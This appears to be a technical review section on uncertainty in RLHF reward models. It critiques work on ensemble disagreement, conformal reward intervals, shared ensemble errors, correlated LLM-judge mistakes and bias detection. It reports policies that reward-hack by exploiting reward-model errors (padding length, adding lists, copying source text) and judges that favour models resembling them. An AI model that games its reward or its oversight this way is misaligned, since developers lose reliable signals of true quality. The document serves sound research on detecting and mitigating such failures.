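A developer may accept the same average reward in exchange for a smaller chance of a bad result. In 2025, Banerjee and colleagues proposed a method for this that leaves the reward unchanged and multiplies the KL penalty on each response by the variance σ² of its score:

reward − σ² log(π/π₀),

where π and π₀ are the response's probabilities under the current and reference policies. Moving probability toward a response is expensive if the reward models disagree about it and cheap if they agree.

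The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp((reward − μ)/σ² − 1), where μ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A response with a very large variance therefore keeps about 37% of its reference probability, whatever its reward. The paper's formula leaves out μ, which can't be right, because adding five points to every reward would then change the policy even though it doesn't change which policy is best.

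Banerjee and colleagues prove that a closely related method is no more likely than its standard counterpart to produce a policy worse than the reference policy. The proof assumes that the error in each response's score is random, averages zero and is independent of the errors in other responses' scores. It therefore doesn't cover a bias toward length, which would raise the scores of many long responses together.

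The main ensemble experiment compared 80 GPT-2 policies trained with the standard method and 80 trained to avoid disagreement. The mean and variance of the reward came from the ten output layers described earlier, which can disagree only because of different starting values and unfinished training. A separate reward model based on Llama 3 8B scored the results, but it was also trained on preference data and may have some of the same biases.

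| | Standard method | Variance-aware method |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance across runs | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Runs that ended below the reference policy | 29% | 5% |

The averages don't differ significantly, so the lower risk came from more consistent results. This benefits a developer who will train only one policy. But all 80 runs appear to have used the same ensemble, in which case the differences between them came from reinforcement learning and sampling. The theorem instead concerns chance errors that would change if the developer trained new reward models.

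Six further experiments had no independent measure of quality. A prompted language model gave each text a range of scores, which was wide if people would probably disagree about the text. The training reward was a random number from this range, and the researchers defined the true reward as the midpoint. The proportion of runs that ended below the reference policy fell in all six experiments, in one case from 36% to 7%. But the errors in these rewards averaged zero by construction, and the method was given their exact variance. This variance represents expected disagreement among people, so the uncertainty is aleatoric.

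### Intervals fitted to human ratings

To use less compute than an ensemble, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train one model to predict several quantiles of a response's rating and use the median as the reward. They then use held-out ratings to choose how many quantile intervals to combine so that the resulting range contains the observed rating 90% of the time. This is a form of conformal prediction, which guarantees the 90% rate on new data of the same kind without assuming a particular distribution.

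The paper applies the ranges in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and compares their scores. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training favors or discourages a response. In the paper's example, a verbose response with a mistaken score of 20 raises the mean of four responses to 9. Its advantage is 1.66, while a good response that scored 8 has an advantage of −0.15.

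Pan and colleagues convert the width of each range into a noise variance. They subtract the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores to estimate the real variation in quality, then multiply each advantage by

real variance / (real variance + that response's noise variance).

In the example, this factor would shrink the verbose response's advantage. The good response's advantage would stay negative, because the method still subtracts the ordinary mean of 9. The method reduces the influence of scores that are uncertain, meaning those with a wide range, whether they are high or low.

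Pan and colleagues make a mistake when they convert width to variance. For a normal distribution, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the center. They divide the full width by 1.645, which doubles the estimated standard deviation and makes the estimated noise variance four times too large. If the scores in a group have a variance of 4 and the true noise variance is 1.2, the calculation gives a noise variance of 4.8. The responses then appear to hardly differ in quality, so the policy learns almost nothing from that group.

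The width of a range can reflect both the spread of human ratings and the model's typical prediction error on familiar responses. The guarantee holds only if new responses resemble the held-out data, so it no longer applies once the policy starts producing different ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift may make the ranges unreliable.

Their abstract reports less reward hacking (exploitation of errors in the reward), but the experiments measure only how well the model predicts existing ratings. On one test set, the mean squared error was 0.387 on the half with the narrowest ranges, 0.433 on the half where a deep ensemble was most confident, and 0.611 on a random half with no uncertainty estimate. The researchers leave a broader evaluation of policy training to future work, so these results don't show whether the reweighting improves a policy's true quality.

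*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward when an ensemble disagrees or when human annotators' ratings vary widely, so its penalty can include both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. These call for different decisions because ensemble disagreement suggests that the average score may be wrong, whereas annotators can disagree about a response whose average score is known exactly. Lowering the reward in the second case reflects a choice to avoid divisive responses.

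### Conservative training before reinforcement learning

Another way to be cautious is to keep the policy close to the reference policy, which doesn't require measuring reward uncertainty. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this can make later overoptimization worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen policy directly on preference comparisons, with three strengths of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and then trained each version by reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. The reward was the average score of three smaller Qwen reward models, each trained on a bootstrap sample of the comparisons.

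The researchers checked the policy's final answers against an answer key, so their measure of true quality did not depend on any reward model. This measure covered only correctness, while the reward models had been trained on general preferences. The researchers measured damage by adding up the amounts by which the relative gain in reward exceeded the relative gain in accuracy.

| Penalty in the first stage | Damage | Average ensemble disagreement |
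|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The most conservative policy's outputs were slightly closer to the reward models' training data, as measured by the network's internal representations, but the reward models disagreed about them more. A policy can therefore stay close to their training data by one measure and still produce responses they disagree about. The reward models came from bootstrap samples, so their disagreement could reflect sampling error as well as chance in finetuning.

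The evidence that conservative training caused the damage is weak. Sahoo and colleagues tested only three penalty values and report no repeated runs. Three unrelated numbers would fall in increasing order one time in six. The measured gap between reward and accuracy was also negative for most of training, which by the paper's definition means that reward grew less than accuracy. At the lowest penalty, the gap reached −3 million, which suggests that the researchers divided by a starting value close to zero.

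Sahoo and colleagues explain this by arguing that a stronger penalty reduces the variety of the policy's outputs, but their proof shows the opposite, and the measured variety was almost the same at all three settings. The KL penalty during reinforcement learning also increased with the first-stage penalty, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages.

The experiment also trained the policy to maximize the ensemble's average score, with no penalty for disagreement, so the policy could still exploit responses on which the reward models disagreed. A fairer test of pessimism would start from the same three policies, hold the later KL penalty fixed, and compare training on the average score with training on a variance-penalized score, using the answer key to judge both.

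## Errors that every ensemble member shares

Penalizing disagreement does little to correct the error when all the reward models overrate a response by similar amounts. Suppose hurried labelers favored long answers, and five reward models trained on their choices give 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 points for each extra hundred words. Padding an answer with 300 useless words then adds 1.5 points on average. If the models agree about everything else, the variance of their scores is about 0.06. Subtracting half the variance from the mean score removes only 0.03 points of the undeserved bonus, and using the lowest of the five scores instead still leaves 1.2 points.

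### Shared and individual error

Write the error of member j at a given response as

eⱼ = c + uⱼ,

where c is the shared error, which is the same for every member, and uⱼ is that member's individual error. Suppose these parts average zero across responses, are independent of one another, and the individual errors all have the same variance. Averaging J members leaves c untouched and divides the variance of the individual part by J:

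variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

To measure disagreement, subtract the mean score from each member's score. The true reward and c both cancel, which leaves only differences between individual errors. The average squared difference is then

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u).

(Dividing by J − 1 instead of J, as in the earlier formula for the standard deviation, gives Var(u) itself.) The table applies these formulas to five members whose errors each have a total variance of 1.

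| Shared variance | Individual variance | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Effective number of members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The error variance of the mean and the disagreement always add up to the total variance of one member's error. If that total stays fixed, disagreement falls by exactly as much as the error variance rises. When disagreement drops from 0.80 to 0.08, the typical error of the mean score more than doubles, from 0.45 to 0.96 points, yet a developer might take the drop as an improvement.

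In practice the total error varies. Unfamiliar responses may increase both parts of it, and disagreement will then be higher where the mean score is less reliable. This could explain why earlier tests found a positive but weak correlation between disagreement and error. High disagreement is a reason to doubt a score, but low disagreement is much weaker evidence that the score is right.

The last column uses the earlier formula for the effective number of independent members, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), where the correlation ρ is the shared fraction of the variance. This number approaches 1/ρ as J grows, so if half the variance is shared, an ensemble of any size is equivalent to at most two independent members.

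### Why the scores can't reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can determine the shared error from the members' scores alone. Suppose all five models give response A a score of 3 and response B a score of 1. A may be two points better, or both responses may have a true reward of 2, with every model overrating A by one point and underrating B by one point.

The general proof uses any function h of the response that averages zero across responses. If h is added to the true reward and subtracted from every member's error, no score changes, because each score is the sum of the true reward and an error. Anything calculated from the scores, such as their variance or the correlations between members, also stays the same. But the error of the mean score changes by −h. Adding members doesn't reveal this change, because h cancels in their scores too.

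A developer can get around this limit by assuming something about the shared error or by using outside evidence about the true reward. For example, a developer who assumes that length has no value can treat any bonus for length as an error and remove it. If people do like longer answers, removing the bonus will make the reward worse.

### How much damage selection can do

Afrin and Shihab limit the damage from best-of-n sampling by noting that the winner's error can't exceed the largest of the n errors in the mean score. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the largest one averages at most

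√(2v log n).

This limits how much the ensemble overrates the winner. The quality lost by picking the winner instead of the best response in the sample is also limited. The winner scores at least as high as the best response, so its error must exceed the best response's error by at least the difference in their quality. The gap between the largest and smallest errors averages at most 2√(2v log n), so the average loss of quality can't be greater than that.

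With five members and n = 32, the limit on overrating is 1.2 points if the members share no error, 2.0 if they share half the error variance, and 2.5 if they share 90% of it. When they share half, even an infinitely large ensemble would lower the limit only from 2.0 to 1.9.

The bound can fail when the errors don't meet its condition on the tails. In the earlier example of a reward model that overrates one response in 1,000 by 10 points, the variance of the error is only about 0.1. For n = 1,000, putting this variance into the formula gives 1.2 points, but the actual average is about 6.3, because 63% of samples contain an overrated response, which then gets the highest score. Afrin and Shihab also extend the bound to searches that choose each candidate after seeing earlier scores, but only if the errors still meet the same tail condition given those scores. Policy training can violate that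 condition by moving toward responses the ensemble overrates.

### Audits of real ensembles

Measuring shared error requires an outside measure of quality, which may be noisy. If this measure is 0.5 points too low for some response, every member appears to overrate that response by an extra 0.5 points. Noise in the measure therefore looks exactly like shared error and doesn't change how much the members disagree. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the error in the ensemble's mean score had a true variance of 0.625, but a measure with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626. The covariance between errors calculated from two independent measures gave an estimate of 0.623.

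This problem affects their audit of four real reward models from three model families, which had an effective number of about 1.5. The ensemble overrated the response it chose from 32 candidates by less than a single model did, 33% less with one generator and 46% less with another, but the loss of quality fell by only 10% and 16%. The audit measured quality with a separate learned reward model. Noise in that model's scores would make the effective number look too low, and any errors it shared with the ensemble would make it look too high.

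A second audit checked answers to school mathematics problems against an answer key instead of using a learned measure. A small language model wrote 32 answers per problem, of which about 3% were correct. Choosing answers by the mean score of five reward models gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the 120 test problems, while a perfect judge would have found one for about 37%. The ensemble beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Using the minimum score or penalizing disagreement gave 10.8%, one more problem than the mean.

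Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn such checks into a guarantee on the loss from selection. With 80 pairs of answers, the guarantee was valid but uninformative in all 855 cases they calculated. The estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so every guaranteed limit on the loss was as large as the largest possible loss. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

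They also trained policies on prompts with high disagreement and compared them with policies trained on random prompts. Over three training seeds, choosing prompts by disagreement raised a held-out judge's score by an average of 0.023 (95% interval −0.023 to 0.069). The experiment was too small to show a benefit or rule one out.

### Five exploits that ensembles did not prevent

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for exploits by comparing the outputs of optimized policies with the preference data. They trained policies against each member of a pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter reward models, and against the members' mean. The table describes the policies trained against the mean.

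| Task | Change during training | Pattern in the human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Answers containing lists rose to about 50% | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists |
| TL;DR | Summaries became about twice as long | Preferred summaries were slightly longer |
| TL;DR | The overlap with the source text doubled | Preferred summaries copied slightly more |
| XSum/NLI | Summaries became much shorter | None, because training used labels on individual examples |
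| XSum/NLI | Fewer summaries contained numbers | None, for the same reason |

Policies trained against individual members changed in similar ways, so the members must reward many of the same features. The members did not always agree, since the share of outputs containing lists reached about 50% for only three of the five. An average can still favor lists if only some members reward them strongly. The researchers tracked features of the outputs, not the spread of the members' scores, so their results don't show how much the members disagreed about each exploit.

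A list or a longer summary is not always worse, but these changes are arguably exploits because they went far beyond anything in the preference data. For the news summaries, the factual consistency objective caused part of the problem, because a short summary without numbers contains fewer claims that could be wrong but tells the reader less.

### Where shared errors come from

Shared training labels can explain the longer summaries and the copying, because labelers slightly favored both and every ensemble member learns that preference. The labels are less likely to explain the lists, which were equally common among preferred and rejected answers.

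Pretraining could explain the lists if the web text contained many helpful answers in list form. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained their networks with different seeds but on the same corpus, so every network could have learned to associate lists with helpfulness. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, but Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit values from their base models, which shows that such inheritance is possible.

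Members can also share an error because they belong to the same model class. In the earlier example, the true value of extra length is ℓ − ℓ²/4, but the reward models can only fit straight lines. Five members with slopes of 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1 would predict between 2.7 and 3.3 points for 300 extra words, when the true value is 0.75. The standard deviation of their predictions is about 0.24, but their mean is too high by 2.25.

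Neural networks trained in the same way may also extrapolate the same wrong trend if the training data doesn't show where the trend changes. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where two choices are about equally likely, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization can move a policy's outputs into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

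### Correlated mistakes among judge models

Studies of prompted judges test on a larger scale whether different developers' models make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer for each of 1,000 items.

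The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation where judges with the same individual error patterns voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of these. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous vote would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time. Disagreement still helped identify errors, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items where at least one judge dissented.

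Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors independent. The three most correlated pairs all came from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

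Some of this correlation may come from ambiguous items, where several judges might choose a defensible label that most annotators rejected. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the effective number was still 2.7. It was 2.0 on RewardBench, where judges choose between two responses and the correct choice is known. This test is the closest to reward modeling, although the judges were prompted language models rather than trained reward models. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge.

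In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found similar correlations in a much larger group of models. They compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random picks among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Tempting wrong answers or mistakes in the answer key could account for some of this agreement.

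Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after allowing for these factors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two, so a developer who chose them for variety might have gained almost none.

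Two accurate models often agree even if their errors are independent, because both are usually right. If each is 90% accurate, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore used a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, as Cohen's kappa does, and also accounts for the probabilities each model assigns to the answers. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers still increased with accuracy.

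Goel and colleagues also found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. For all nine judges, similarity and score were still correlated after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If a policy and its judge share a misconception, the judge can reward the policy for repeating it.

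Most of the models in these studies have since been superseded. More accurate models tend to make more similar errors, so there is little reason to expect current judges to be more independent, but this trend doesn't measure how correlated their errors are.

### Making the members more diverse

Reducing the correlation between members helps more than adding members with the same correlation. Kohli calculates that reducing it from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise the effective number of judges in the nine-judge panel from 2.2 to 3.5. At the original correlation, the effective number could not exceed 2.6 however many judges were added.

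Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several distinct smaller models for this purpose. This adds the cost of pretraining, and smaller models may be less accurate. Adding weak members can lower the quality of the average. On another of Kohli's datasets, the full panel was right 77.7% of the time, while its best member was right 84.2% of the time. A developer would need answers from outside the panel to identify that member.

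New pretraining runs also leave any bias in the labels unchanged. A developer could make a labeling bias show up as disagreement by training each member on labels from a different group of people, working under different instructions or time limits. The ensemble would still not detect a bias that all the groups share. With a fixed labeling budget, each member would also have fewer comparisons. In the linear example, dividing 1,000 comparisons among five members multiplies each member's sampling variance by about five, but averaging the members divides it by five, so the mean would lose little precision.

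### Measuring distance from the training data

Distance-aware methods, which account for how far a response is from the training data, can report uncertainty about an unfamiliar response even if every plausible model gives it the same score. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) treats an input's distance from the training data and its distance from the decision boundary as equally important. A predicted preference of 99% is far from the boundary, so it looks certain even if the training data contains nothing like the two responses.

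That paper's method, the spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP), limits how much the network's weight matrices can stretch a vector, so that the hidden layers roughly preserve distances between inputs. It also replaces the output layer with one that approximates a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty depends on how close an input is to the training data.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, applied SNGP to a model that reads two responses together and predicts the difference in their rewards. This avoids the arbitrary constant in separate scores. The model passes the network's final features through many random cosine functions to produce a vector φ. After training, one more pass through the data gives a covariance matrix Σ, calculated almost exactly as for the Bayesian linear head. For a new pair, the uncertainty is

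u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ),

where λ is a scaling factor. The model divides the predicted reward difference by u. If the raw difference is 3 and u is close to 1, the predicted preference is 95%. If the pair is unlike the training data and u is 3, the prediction falls to 73%. The cosine functions keep φ at roughly constant length, so u levels off far from the data, whereas the standard error from a linear head keeps growing.

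Dividing by u makes the prediction less confident but never changes which response the model prefers. Xu and colleagues therefore send the most uncertain pairs to a stronger language model that reasons before judging. Their reward model was less accurate on more uncertain pairs, and its uncertainty was higher on two benchmarks than on the dataset it was trained on. Sending uncertain pairs to the stronger model improved accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs, and it also produced better policies.

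SNGP needs only one model and one pass per input, whereas ensembles and dropout need several passes. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), which introduced the method, reports only a small overhead. But comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 predictions instead of eight scores, and the stronger judge is much slower than a reward model and may share the reward model's mistakes.

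Distance-aware estimates don't detect bias in the labels for familiar responses, since additional biased labels make the model more confident. They can also flag good responses, because a policy has to move away from the training data to write better answers than the data contains.

The result also depends on how a developer measures distance. Sahoo and colleagues found more disagreement about outputs closer to the training data, measuring closeness by the angle between each output's internal representation and the average representation of a sample of training examples. But an output close to the average may be unlike any training example. If half the training answers are very short and half very long, for instance, an answer of medium length will be close to the average. SNGP's covariance matrix uses every training pair, so it is less prone to this mistake, but it still relies on features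 the network learned from those pairs.

### Bringing in outside evidence

A small set of fresh human labels can expose a suspected shared error. In the example at the start of this section, the mean bonus for 300 words of padding is 1.5 points, so the ensemble predicts that people will prefer the padded version 82% of the time. If careful judges compare 100 such pairs and split evenly, the prediction is 32 percentage points too high, which is more than six times the standard error of 5 points.

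If each comparison takes five minutes, as Gleave and Irving assume, 100 comparisons take about a working day. The 100,000 comparisons that Afrin and Shihab's guarantee would need take more than four years of full-time work. Testing for a suspected error takes far less time because the developer already knows where to look, while the guarantee has to cover errors nobody has thought of.

Exact checks require almost no resources per response, but they cover only some tasks and some kinds of quality. They can also be uninformative when every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Afrin and Shihab tried to check generated programs by running tests, but the programs failed every test, so the results couldn't distinguish between them.

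Using another learned reward model as the outside measure is easier but less reliable. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families and found that the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the two models must have been a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts, where developers have no exact check.

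A simulated robotics experiment in *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) suggests that using real outcomes can help. The robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Penalizing disagreement among models of the robot's movement raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%. Penalizing the risk predicted by a small network trained on past collisions lowered the rate to 14%, and penalizing closeness to obstacles lowered it to 1%. Disagreement was high where movement was hard to predict, which had little to do with where the obstacles were.

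Wang recommends checking any warning signal against real outcomes before using it. Ensemble disagreement ranked a dangerous state above a safe one 60% of the time, while the network trained on collisions did so 97% of the time. A developer could run the same test on a reward model ensemble by carefully labeling some of the policy's outputs. The collision results are weak evidence about language models, because the ensemble predicted physical movement, not reward.

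### Searching for shared biases

Some biases recur across strong reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as biases toward the styles of particular language models and sensitivity to the order of answers. A simple linear correction to the models' internal representations that used little labeled data reduced some of these biases, but others persisted.

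Corrections like these require a developer to name the bias in advance. *BiasReducer* (2026) covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. These would cover the list formatting and changes in length that Eisenstein and colleagues found, but not the copying or the missing numbers.

Some researchers automate the search for biases that nobody has listed. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, do this without access to the reward model's internal workings. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations for a reward model's choices and tests them with counterfactuals, which are responses edited to change only one feature. It identified six potential biases from 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model. Fine-tuning on data built from such biases improved three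 reward models on two benchmarks of bias and reward hacking, while largely preserving their general accuracy.

A counterfactual test measures how much a feature affects the score, but not how much it should. If adding a list raises the score by one point, we need evidence about what people want to tell whether the increase is an error. *RewardExplainer* therefore also compares its candidates with human preferences.

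*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses the reward model to search for its own failures, without a list of attributes or large-scale relabeling. This could greatly reduce the number of responses people must inspect. But Afrin and Shihab's proof implies that the reward model's scores can't establish which of those responses are failures, so the search still needs some outside judgement of quality.
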